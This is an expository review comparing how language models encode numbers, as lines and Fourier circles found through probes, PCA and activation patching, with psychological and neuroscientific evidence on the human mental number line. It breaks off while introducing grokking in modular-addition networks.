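# Number Representations in Language Models and the Human Mental Number Line

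## The question and the terms it needs

A number representation is the form in which a mind or a machine holds a number while working with it. Psychologists usually describe the human form as a mental number line, an ordered continuum on which each number has a position and larger numbers are squeezed closer together. Researchers have found both lines and circles inside language models, the text-predicting networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The two arrangements place different numbers close together. On a compressed line, 37 and 38 are very close, and 47 is about nine times as far from 37 as 38 is. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 37 and 47 fall on the same point because both end in 7, and 38 is 36 degrees further round.

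Most accounts describe the human mental number line as log-compressed, meaning that equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 20 as 20 is from 40. The evidence for the line comes largely from response times. People pick the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart, which psychologists call the distance effect. A machine that adds by representing numbers on circles could give the same sums as a person without having anything like that line inside. Whether it would share the person's concept of number depends on what "share" means, and on some measurements that need explaining first.

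### How a language model holds a number

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or groups of one or more digits. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1-8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, and that the older GPT-J has one for every integer up to 361. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that Mistral-7B splits numbers into single digits, so it reads 347 as separate tokens for 3, 4 and 7.

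The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed list of values (a vector). Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 values per token, and the list for 37 is the same in "37 apples" as in "37 + 10". Facts about the number, such as its size or its last digit, are usually spread across many of the values.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer adds to the vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. The vector at a given token and layer is a hidden state, and unlike the embedding, it depends on the surrounding text. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A model that can add gives 47 the highest logit after "37 + 10 =".

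A Fourier feature of period T is a part of a number's vector that varies as cos(2πn/T) or sin(2πn/T), where n is the number. A cosine and a sine of the same period together place n on a circle. Two numbers land on the same point when they leave the same remainder on division by T. This remainder is called the residue and is written n mod T. For T = 10 the residue is the last digit, and for T = 2 it shows whether n is odd or even. A line combined with several circles of different periods makes a generalized helix, the shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the hidden states of the models they studied.

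### Tools for looking inside

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the circle of period 10, 37 and 38 have a similarity of 0.81, 37 and 47 of 1, and 37 and 42 of −1. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, use cosine similarity as a stand-in for reaction time, reasoning that people are slow to compare numbers whose representations are similar. For models, this link is assumed rather than measured, because one pass through a model takes the same time whichever digits the input contains.

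Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which vectors vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. It can reduce the thousands of values in each vector to two or three, which fit on a graph. When Kantamneni and Tegmark applied it to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, the first component rose roughly linearly with the number. Over a longer range it jumped at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. PCA finds the directions of largest variation, but the model may not use them.

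A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's vectors, such as the last digit of a number n from the embedding of n. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Even a claim that the vectors contain number information needs care. Cacioli's probe used 4,096 values to fit only 26 numbers. It fitted them perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not be used to compare layers. Scoring a probe on examples it was not trained on reveals this kind of overfitting. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, trained probes to predict a number's order of magnitude. The probes explained over 93% of the variation in the training examples, but at best between 54% and 69% in new ones, depending on the model. A probe can also score poorly because of its own limitations, so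 *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) treats probe accuracy as a lower bound on what the vectors hold.

Finding a striking pattern in a network's embeddings is also no substitute for testing them with a probe. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on the same text, including a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design. Both developed Fourier features of period 10, and the LSTM's were stronger. Yet a linear probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer's embeddings but did no better than chance on the LSTM's. In the LSTM's embeddings, numbers that share a last digit scatter so widely that the ten groups overlap.

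Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden state. A researcher copies part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers, then copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. The model answered 3, the first number in the pair, so the copied activations carried the position of the larger number. If they had carried its value, the model would have answered 60. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the original hidden state with their fitted helix to test whether the fit captures the information required for addition.

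Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by their tables of distances. As *The topology of representational geometry* describes it, a researcher measures how far apart a system holds every pair of items, does the same for another system, and correlates the two tables. One of them may also come straight from a theory. For four numbers, three theories of number give these tables:

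| Pair | Evenly spaced line | Log-compressed line (log of the ratio) | Circle of period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 and 38 | 1 | 0.027 | 36° |
| 37 and 42 | 5 | 0.127 | 180° |
| 37 and 47 | 10 | 0.239 | 0° |
| 38 and 42 | 4 | 0.100 | 144° |
| 38 and 47 | 9 | 0.213 | 36° |
| 42 and 47 | 5 | 0.112 | 180° |

Researchers often use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries and equals 1 when the orders agree. Here it is 0.99 between the two lines and about −0.35 between either line and the circle. Six pairs are enough to distinguish a line from a circle, but these numbers are too close together to determine whether the line is compressed. Cacioli uses 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which give 325 pairs, and the two lines can be told apart over that range.

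### Three standards of sameness

Two systems may share number concepts in the sense that they give the same answers, represent numbers at the same distances from each other, or use the same code for the same operation.

Giving the same answers is the easiest standard to test and the least informative about how a system works internally. For example, a person, a pocket calculator and a language model all give 84 for 37 + 47.

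Two systems have the same distances if they share the same pattern of near and far: if 37 is closer to 38 than to 47 in one, it is closer in the other too. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named this kind of match second-order isomorphism in 1970. It requires only that relations correspond, whereas a first-order match would require the code to resemble the thing itself, for example by giving a larger number a larger code. Shepard and Chipman had people judge how similar US states are in shape, from the names alone and from outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. RSA turns this idea into a general method. Its practical appeal, as *Representational geometry* explains, is that researchers don't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of a network. Hu and colleagues found such a match within single models. The codes for 1 to 9 occupied largely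 separate directions in different tasks, such as counting apples or naming the next number, yet the arrangement of the nine numbers hardly changed.

Same code in use is the most demanding, because it requires both systems to rely on the same kind of code when they carry out the same operation, so that changing the code changes the answer in the way the account predicts. Patching can establish this for a model. The evidence for people is less direct, because researchers can't replace a person's representation of 37 with one of 47 in the middle of a sum. Psychologists have to infer the code mostly from reaction times, errors and brain recordings.

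A system can meet one standard and fail another. Cacioli found log-compressed distances for numbers, durations and lengths in both main models tested, but both models did no better than guessing on the questions about durations and lengths. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B represents numbers on a curve but compares them largely using a single straight direction. A table of distances based on the whole curve would describe a real feature of the model, but not how it compares numbers.

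### Marr's levels of analysis

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of how such descriptions fit together, using a cash register as his example. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits the way prices combine. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. The level of hardware covers what carries out those steps. A child who adds from right to left and carries the tens may be using the register's algorithm on different hardware.

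Marr also explained why the choice of representation matters. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2. Binary does the opposite, and Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward. Lines and circles differ in the same way, because a number's size is easy to read from its position on a line, while its last digit is easy to read from its position on a circle of period 10.

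The "same answers" standard belongs to the "what" half of Marr's level of computational theory. "Same distances" concerns representation. "Same code in use" concerns both representation and algorithm, and it is stricter than "same distances" because, as Marr pointed out, one representation often allows several algorithms. None of the standards concerns hardware, so the difference between neurons and chips does not settle the question by itself. Mistakes and delays are more informative than correct answers because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr made this observation and for this reason tied psychophysics, the measurement of how perception varies with the stimulus, to the level of representation and algorithm.

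### What would count as sharing a concept

For a functionalist, a concept is whatever does a certain job. Giving the same answers as humans is then strong evidence of having the same concept, provided that the answers cover the whole job. If correct sums were enough, a cash register would have the concept of number. A system that also compares, estimates, counts and detects its own errors is a much stronger candidate. Having the same distances between numbers adds little unless those distances affect what the system does, for example by making some comparisons harder than others. The system doesn't need to use the same code as humans, since the job can be done in Roman numerals or in binary. However, it is hard to decide how finely to describe the job. If having the human concept includes being more likely to confuse 37 with 38 than with 47, a purely circular code can't do the job, so the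 choice of code matters.

Others tie number concepts to perceived quantity. The Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* explains that people treat digits much as they treat lines of different lengths. It describes an experiment in which Attila Krajcsi had people compare digits in one condition and dot patterns in another. Hu and colleagues summarise the usual theory behind this view, which is that humans have an evolutionarily old system for estimating amounts and a symbolic system, learned through culture, for exact calculation. If "three" gets its meaning from its link to three visible things, correct answers show only skill with symbols. Finding the same distances in a model would be suggestive, but small numbers are far more common in text than large ones, and the model might pick up its spacing from that alone. Even finding the same code in use would not be enough if the model used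 it only on digits. On this view, the code for the digit 3 must also respond to three dots, which cannot be tested in a model that takes in only text.

### Which models the evidence covers

Current models are clearly good at mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

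Almost everything researchers know about number codes comes from much weaker models. Researchers need access to a model's internals, so they use open models that anyone can download, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Kantamneni and Tegmark used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and Bassi and Tomar used models with 2 to 9 billion. Hindupur and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Cacioli all used models with about 8 billion or fewer. Bassi and Tomar took their approach from a rare study of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that study examined how the model keeps count of the characters in a line of text, not how it represents a written number such as 37.

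Fu and colleagues also probed a large open model, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, but only its embeddings and not its hidden states. Their probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly, as they did in the small models. The probe for the remainder on division by 7 scored 84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On Llama-3-8B, the same probe did no better than chance.

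## What experiments on people found about number, 1967 to 2026

Educated adults almost never make a mistake when asked which of two digits is larger, so their answers reveal little about how they decide. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, considered several possibilities. People might remember the answer for every pair of digits, count the steps from one digit to the other, or judge digits the way they judge physical quantities such as length. Response times can help to separate these possibilities. If people remember the answers, comparing 1 and 9 should take about as long as comparing 5 and 6. If they count the steps, 1 and 9 should take longer. If they judge digits like lengths, 1 and 9 should be faster, because people compare two lengths faster when the lengths differ more.

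Ballan (2012), in *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison*, describes the experiment. People saw two digits and pressed the button on the side of the larger one. Their response times fell as the difference between the digits grew, and this distance effect favours the third idea. Moyer and Landauer also fitted a formula to the times, which Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, give as:

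response time ∝ log(larger / (larger − smaller))

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.12 for 1 and 9 but 1.79 for 5 and 6. It also gives 0.69 for 1 and 2 but 2.20 for 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by one. This is the size effect, in which people compare small numbers faster than large ones at the same distance. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so it predicts that comparing 2 and 4 takes as long as comparing 4 and 8. Under the formula, the distance and size effects are therefore both effects of the ratio.

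A later experiment gives times for individual pairs. Banks, Fujii and Kayra-Stuart (1976), in *Semantic Congruity Effects in Comparative Judgments of Magnitudes of Digits*, tested 18 students on all pairs of digits from 1 to 9 that differ by one, two or three. When the students had to choose the larger digit, their times averaged 596 milliseconds for a difference of one, 566 for two and 545 for three. Some of the pairs behind these averages are:

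| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Value of the formula | Mean time to choose the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 545 ms |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.79 | 637 ms |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 1.13 | 2.20 | 590 ms |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.41 | 534 ms |
| 7 and 9 | 2 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 586 ms |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 551 ms |
| 6 and 9 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 552 ms |

The formula fits the general trend but not every pair. The students compared 8 and 9 faster than 5 and 6, probably because 9 was the largest digit in the experiment. Anyone who sees a 9 can choose it without looking at the other digit.

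Counting could still explain the distance effect indirectly. In 1971 John Parkman proposed that people count up from the bottom until they reach the smaller digit, then choose the other one. The smaller digit tends to be lower in pairs that are further apart, averaging 4.5 for pairs one apart and 3.5 for pairs three apart, so the count would end sooner. Banks and colleagues point out that if people recognised digits by counting up to them, they would name 8 more slowly than 2, and they don't. They also note that some of the distance effect remains after allowing for the size of the smaller digit.

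### Two models of the ratio effect

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can reliably notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity they are judging. The law holds approximately for many physical quantities, including weight and brightness. The ratio effect suggests that it also holds for number, and there are two standard explanations.

In the logarithmic model, each number sits at its logarithm on the mental number line, and every position is equally blurred. The distance from 1 to 2 is ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69, while the distance from 8 to 9 is ln 9 − ln 8 = 0.12, so 8 and 9 overlap much more than 1 and 2.

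The other model, scalar variability, spaces the numbers evenly but makes the blur around each number grow in proportion to the number. The numbers 8 and 9 are again harder to tell apart than 1 and 2, in this model because the blur around 8 is eight times as wide as the blur around 1.

Suppose the blur follows a normal distribution, and a person chooses whichever number produces the larger internal value. Let r be the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The probability of an error is:

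- Φ(−ln r / (σ√2)) in the logarithmic model, where σ is the constant standard deviation of the blur
- Φ(−(r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²))) in the scalar model, where w is the standard deviation of the blur divided by the number

Both expressions depend only on the ratio. The constant w is one common definition of the Weber fraction. If w and σ are both 0.2, a reasonable value for briefly shown dots, each model predicts that people comparing 8 dots with 9 will be wrong about 34% of the time. For 1 and 2, the logarithmic model predicts an error rate of 0.7% and the scalar model 1.3%. The models therefore differ most on easy comparisons, where errors are rare and a few lapses of attention could hide the difference.

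Neither model sets a limit below which people cannot tell two quantities apart. With the same values, someone comparing 100 dots with 101 would be right about 51% of the time. *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026) puts the adult threshold at a ratio of about 1.1, but this is where people stop being reliable. In a study covered by Scientific American's *Humans Can Spot Tiny Numerical Differences*, a model with no limit fitted people's judgements better than one with a limit.

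The two models differ in how they would support arithmetic. On an evenly spaced line, adding 5 always means moving the same distance. On a logarithmic line, moving from 1 to 6 covers 1.79 units, but moving from 50 to 55 covers only 0.10. Comparison tasks can't reveal this difference because they don't involve addition.

### Placing numbers on a line

Asking people to mark where numbers belong on a drawn line looks like a more direct test of spacing. *Examining the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition* (Skagenholt, Träff and colleagues, 2018) summarises the finding that young children leave wide gaps between small numbers and crowd the large ones together, while older children space them more evenly. In the best-known study, Robert Siegler and John Opfer (2003) gave children and adults a line from 0 to 1,000. Second graders' marks followed a logarithmic curve, but those of sixth graders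 and adults were close to evenly spaced. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 1,000, the number 100 belongs two thirds of the way along, compared with about a tenth of the way on an evenly spaced line.

Children get older and go to school at the same time, so these results can't show which of the two changes their answers. In 2008 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues gave a similar task to the Munduruku, an Amazonian people whose language has few number words. The line had one dot at one end and ten at the other. Munduruku adults and children both spaced the numbers in between roughly logarithmically. American adults spaced small numbers evenly, but they also gave compressed answers when there were too many dots to count in the time available. Growing up is therefore not enough to produce even spacing. Schooling is a likely cause, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

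People's marks on a number line can be compressed even if their mental representation of number isn't. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, cite another explanation, that people blend the number in front of them with numbers they saw earlier in the task. This shifts their marks and can produce a curve that looks logarithmic. Evenly spaced marks don't rule out a compressed representation either, since an adult can work out that 500 is half of 1,000 and mark the middle of the line. Educated adults place digits evenly on a line but still take longer to compare 8 and 9 than 1 and 2.

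### Small numbers and the left side

The mental number line also seems to have a direction. In an experiment that Ballan describes, people pressed a left or right key to judge whether numbers were smaller or larger than a reference number. On average, they were faster when small numbers called for the left key and large numbers for the right. Dehaene, Serge Bossini and Pascal Giraux named this the SNARC effect (Spatial-Numerical Association of Response Codes) in 1993. In their study, the effect appeared even though people only had to say whether numbers were odd or even, so size was irrelevant to the answer. People responded faster to 4 and 5 with the right key when the numbers ran from 0 to 5, but with the left key when they ran from 4 to 9.

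Whether people link small numbers with the left or the right depends on culture. In 2009 Samuel Shaki, Martin Fischer and William Petrusic compared Canadians, who read words and numbers from left to right, with Palestinians, who read both from right to left. The Canadians linked small numbers with the left and the Palestinians linked them with the right. Israelis, who read Hebrew from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed no reliable link in either direction. If everyone has a mental number line, reading and counting habits probably determine its direction.

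The SNARC effect may not depend on a mental number line. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova suggest that people link the concept "small" with "left" and "large" with "right", much as they link other pairs of opposites. The effect would then reflect how people connect two sets of labels rather than how they lay out numbers in space.

### Number neurons and a map in the brain

Recordings from single neurons provide evidence that doesn't depend on key presses or drawn lines. In 2002 Andreas Nieder, David Freedman and Earl Miller reported that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. A neuron that prefers four dots fires less for three or five, and less still for two. Nieder and Miller later found that plots of these responses were more symmetrical on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. This supports the logarithmic model, at least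 for dots and those neurons. Researchers have since found number-tuned neurons in people by recording from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some of these neurons respond to zero, shown either as an empty set or as the digit 0. Zero has no logarithm, so a strictly logarithmic line needs an adjustment to include it, such as using ln(n + 1).

Brain scans can cover much more of the brain, though in less detail. In *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain*, Valério, Debray and colleagues (2026) scanned 20 adults with a 7-tesla machine, whose strong magnetic field let them measure activity in voxels, or cubes of brain tissue, only 1.2 millimetres wide. The participants saw 12 numbers, which were the integers from 0 to 5 and the fractions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/2 and 5/2. Each number appeared for one second, and the participants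 judged whether it was larger or smaller than the one before. They took an average of 808 milliseconds to respond when both numbers were integers and 1,192 when both were fractions. The distance effect appeared for pairs of integers, pairs of fractions, and pairs with one of each.

Each number produced its own pattern of activity across the voxels. Valério and colleagues averaged the patterns over all participants and applied principal component analysis. The first component separated fractions from integers, and the second put all 12 numbers almost perfectly in order of magnitude, so the participants' brains had registered the value of 1/4 and not just its digits. In several regions linked to mathematics, the pattern for 1/4 was closer to the pattern for 0 than to that for 4. The two components explained 36% of the variation, so most of it followed neither number type nor magnitude. They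 were also less consistent in individuals, with the first appearing in 14 of the 20 participants and the second in 13.

In one region, voxels were also arranged by the size of the number they responded to most. This region was the front part of the intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain) and the tissue next to it. Voxels that responded most to small numbers lay further forward than those that responded most to larger ones. The integer a voxel responded to most was strongly correlated with the fraction it responded to most in this region (0.69), but not across all the regions linked to mathematics (0.09). Few voxels responded most to 4 or 5, so the map is clearest for the smallest numbers.

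This is good evidence that educated adults can put integers and fractions on a common scale, but they may not always do so. The task mixed the two and required a comparison on every trial, which gave participants a reason to build such a scale. Valério and colleagues accept that the task may have created the shared scale rather than strengthened an existing one. The study also doesn't establish how the brain spaces numbers. The numbers formed a curve in a two-dimensional plot of the similarities between patterns, but the plotting method can itself bend a straight line. The fractions also stopped at 2.5, which may have made the larger integers stand apart.

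### The Discrete Semantic System

Some researchers doubt that people treat written digits like lengths. Banks and colleagues found an early reason for doubt, the semantic congruity effect. Students took 590 milliseconds to choose the larger of 8 and 9 but 694 to choose the smaller, although both questions require the same comparison. For 2 and 3, choosing the smaller was slightly faster. A simple comparison of positions on a line doesn't explain why the wording matters. Banks and colleagues proposed that people first label each digit "small" or "large" and look more closely only if both get the same label. In their account, two digits labeled "large" don't match the instruction "choose smaller", so people need an extra step to relabel them.

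Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova developed a related idea into a general alternative, the Discrete Semantic System. In this account, people estimate the number of dots with an approximate number system that follows Weber's law, but store digits and number words in a network of linked concepts, much like the words of a language. The size and distance effects for digits then have separate causes. The size effect arises because people see small numbers more often than large ones and so process the small ones faster. The distance effect may arise because people associate each digit with "small" or "large" to a different degree, and these associations differ much more between 1 and 9 than between 5 and 6.

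The two accounts are hard to distinguish with ordinary digits. A simple version of the network account, in which a higher score means an easier comparison, is:

ease = a₁ × (larger − smaller) + a₂ × (1/larger + 1/smaller) + b

The first term produces the distance effect. The second represents how often people encounter the two numbers, and a₁, a₂ and b are constants. With a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 1 and b = 0, the score is 4.31 for 1 and 9, 1.90 for 1 and 2, and 0.64 for 8 and 9. The ratio formula ranks these pairs in the same order of difficulty. Over all pairs from 1 to 9, the two formulas' predictions correlate at −0.89. The correlation is negative only because a high value means an easy comparison in this formula and a hard one in the ratio formula.

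The best evidence for the network account comes from an experiment that separated a number's value from how often it is the larger of a pair. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught students unfamiliar symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, but none for 4, 5 or 6. The students then compared every pair equally often. The number 3 was the larger in 40% of its comparisons and 7 in 60%, a difference of 20 percentage points, which is the same as between 1 and 2. People should therefore treat 3 and 7 as four steps apart if value causes the distance effect, but as one step apart if the effect comes from associating each number with how often it is the larger.

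The association account explained 79% of the variation in average response times among the 19 students in the analysis, against 54% for the value account. Each explained 71% of the variation in error rates. Krajcsi and Kojouharova later reported that the distance effect for ordinary digits also follows associations when an experiment leaves out some of the numbers. When they repeated the design with sets of 5, 10, 15, 35, 40 and 45 dots, value explained 62% of the variation in response times, against 44% for association. People therefore seem to handle a gap in the range differently for symbols and for dots.

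A mental number line could still be consistent with this result if it adjusts to the task. In SNARC experiments, 5 can count as small in one set of numbers and large in another. A line that spread out to fit the symbols in use might also put 3 and 7 next to each other. Supporters of the line would then have to explain why it doesn't adjust the same way for dots.

The evidence on the size effect has become less clear. In the 2016 experiment with new symbols, the size effect mainly followed how often each symbol appeared, as the network account predicts. But Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026) found that frequency also has some influence on comparisons of dots. When large sets appeared more often than small ones, the size effect in response times weakened but did not reverse.

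If the distance and size effects both come from ratio, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Garsmeur and colleagues tested this in 44 adults. The correlation was −0.81 for dots, where the negative sign means that the two effects were strong in the same people. For single digits it was only −0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. This fits the network account. However, only 25 participants had a clear size effect for digits, and among them the correlation was −0.71. Some people may compare digits by magnitude while others rely on learned associations. The researchers chose these 25 because they showed both effects, so the result needs repeating in a new sample.

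The same participants provided some evidence for a shared system. Those with a stronger ratio effect for dots also tended to have a stronger one for single digits, with a correlation of 0.56. Earlier studies had not found a significant link between the two tasks, according to *A comes before B, like 1 comes before 2*, a brain-imaging paper on numbers and letters. Research on priming provides evidence against a single source of distance effects. In priming, people process a number more easily after seeing one close to it. If this effect and the distance effect in comparison both came from the same overlap between neighbouring numbers, they should be correlated. Krajcsi and Szűcs (2022), in *Symbolic number comparison and number priming do not rely on the same mechanism*, found no strong correlation between them.

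The network account currently explains digit comparison better than a fixed line does. Krajcsi and colleagues still accept the approximate number system for dots, but they disagree with supporters of the line about whether people also use that system when they read "7".

### Tens, units and parity

People know that 47 is odd and that it ends in 7. An approximate magnitude includes neither fact, so people must also represent number in other ways. A fair comparison between people and language models has to include these other representations as well as the mental number line.

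In 1975 Roger Shepard, Dan Kilpatric and James Cunningham asked people to judge how similar the digits from 0 to 9 are, as abstract numbers and in several written and visual forms. Judgements of the abstract numbers depended on magnitude and on whether the numbers were odd or even. In 1983 Kevin Miller and Rochel Gelman compared children of different ages with adults. The youngest children relied mostly on how close two numbers are in the counting sequence. Older children and adults also grouped numbers by parity and by multiplication, so that 2, 4 and 8 belonged together. These judgements show which relations people know about and consider important, but not that people use all of them when comparing or adding.

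People can pick up on parity even when the task doesn't require it. Retter and Schiltz (2025), in *Implicit Learning of Parity and Magnitude Associations with Number Color*, showed adults coloured digits and asked them only to report the colour. For 27 participants, even digits were usually blue and odd digits usually yellow. Their accuracy was 92.4% when a digit had its usual colour and 89.3% when it did not. Another 27 participants saw an arbitrary mixture of odd and even digits in each colour, and the difference in accuracy was too small to be reliable. Afterwards, both groups chose colours for two-digit numbers printed in black. The first group chose the colour matching the number's parity 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the second group. These numbers were new to the experiment, so the participants could not have relied on remembered colours for individual digits alone. However,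 they may have used just the final digit, which determines parity.

Retter and Schiltz ran the same test with small digits in green and large ones in red. The effect was weaker and not reliably larger than in the corresponding control group. Magnitude can still affect people's responses when they don't need it, however. Ballan describes experiments by Avishai Henik and Joseph Tzelgov in which people chose the digit printed in larger type. They were slower when that digit had the smaller value.

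People might judge a two-digit number such as 47 as a single quantity or as a 4 and a 7. When they compare two-digit numbers with a fixed standard, their response times fall fairly smoothly as the numbers get further from it, which suggests that they judge the whole number. But the times also jump at the edge of the standard's decade when the standard is 55 or 66, though not when it is 65. The results are compatible with people comparing whole numbers, but also with people comparing the tens while the units interfere.

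In 2001 Hans-Christoph Nuerk, Ulrich Weger and Klaus Willmes found stronger evidence that people process the digits of a two-digit number separately. People compare 42 and 57 faster than 47 and 62, though both pairs are 15 apart. The larger number has the larger units digit in the first pair but the smaller one in the second. A logarithmic line predicts a slight advantage for the first pair because its ratio is larger, but Nuerk and colleagues found that the effect remained after allowing for overall magnitude. The units digits therefore influence people even though the tens digits are enough to determine the answer.

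Decimals can reverse the distance effect. Garsmeur and colleagues found that when the first decimals differed by one, people were faster when the numbers were closer together. They used pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, which are 0.02 apart, and 0.48 and 0.56, which are 0.08 apart. The closer pair has final digits that are further apart, 9 and 1 rather than 8 and 6, so the researchers concluded that people were comparing digits in the same position. In another experiment, adding "0." to two-digit numbers hardly changed the pattern of response times, which suggests that people ignored the prefix and read 0.47 as 47.

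### Three codes and mental arithmetic

Dehaene's triple-code model, from 1992, is the best-known attempt to explain people's various number abilities together. In this model, people represent numbers as written digits, spoken words and approximate magnitudes, and translate between the three. They can use digits to judge parity, words to recall multiplication facts, and magnitudes to compare or estimate.

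Brain damage can impair some number abilities while sparing others. Skagenholt and colleagues describe a patient, Mr M, who could read digits and number words easily after an injury to the right parietal lobe. He had largely lost the ability to compare numbers, and did no better than chance at addition and subtraction, but he could still divide marbles between fictional characters. Another patient, whose dementia had damaged the left temporal lobe, could compare digits and sets of dots but had trouble understanding and producing number words.

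Scans of healthy people show less separation. Skagenholt and colleagues scanned 46 adults as they compared digits, number words and sets of dots. Some brain areas responded differently to the three formats, as the model predicts, but all three tasks also activated an overlapping network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including areas involved in attention. The researchers concluded that the model was partly right and needed revision. Earlier scans that they cite found no overlap between the detailed activity patterns for digits and for dots in the intraparietal sulcus, so two tasks can activate the same region without using the same code.

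It is also unclear how much calculation depends on the way numbers are written. Ballan contrasts the triple-code model with two alternatives. Michael McCloskey argued that people convert every number into a single abstract form before calculating. Jamie Campbell argued that notation and calculation interact, after finding that people added and multiplied faster and more accurately with digits than with number words. Part of that difference could come from reading the words rather than from calculating.

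The triple-code model includes two routes for arithmetic. People can retrieve a familiar result such as 3 × 7 = 21 directly, as a learned verbal fact. When they have no stored answer, as is common in subtraction, they take an indirect route and work with quantities. Longer sums usually combine retrieval with a procedure. To add 37 and 47 the way taught at school, a person recalls that 7 + 7 = 14, writes the 4, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8, which gives 84. A person can do this without knowing the approximate size of either number, although a rough estimate of 80 or 90 is a useful check.

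### Do people place numbers on circles?

People who judge parity or add units digits use the same information that a language model can store on circles of period 2 and 10, but people could store it in other ways. The labels "odd" and "even" are enough for parity, and the last digit of a written number is already visible.

Behaviour shows that people don't compare digits using only a circle of period 10. On such a circle, 1 and 9 are 72 degrees apart, while 5 and 8 are 108 degrees apart. If people used only this circle, they would find 1 and 9 harder to compare than 5 and 8, which is the opposite of the distance effect. People could still represent digits on a circle as well as a line, without using the circle for comparison. Behaviour may also show a trace of grouping by fives. In 2010 Frank Domahs and colleagues reported that people compare digits two apart more slowly when at least one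 of them is greater than 5, but the ordinary size effect also predicts slower responses to larger digits.

The scan by Valério and colleagues could not have distinguished a line from a circle of period 10. The integers from 0 to 5 cover only half of such a circle, where numbers that differ more are always further apart, as they are on a line. The result would look like a curved line. This is roughly what the study found, though Valério and colleagues have simpler explanations for the curve. A clearer test would be to scan people while they read numbers up to 30 or more. If the numbers lie on a line, the activity pattern for 7 should be most similar to the pattern for 12, less similar to that for 17, and least similar to that for 27. If they lie on a circle of period 10, the patterns for 7, 17 and 27 should match, and the pattern for 12 should be the most different from them.

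## Circular number codes found inside networks, 2022 to 2025

Researchers first found circles in small networks whose only task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 equals 1. Researchers trained these networks on a sample of sums with answers, not on text, and represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that such networks can memorise the sample quickly but start getting new sums right only after much more training. They called this delayed success grokking.

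In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) looked at the embeddings of a transformer as it learned addition modulo 53. While the network had only memorised its training sums, principal component analysis showed no pattern. When it began to answer every new sum correctly, the 53 numbers formed a circle in the first two components.

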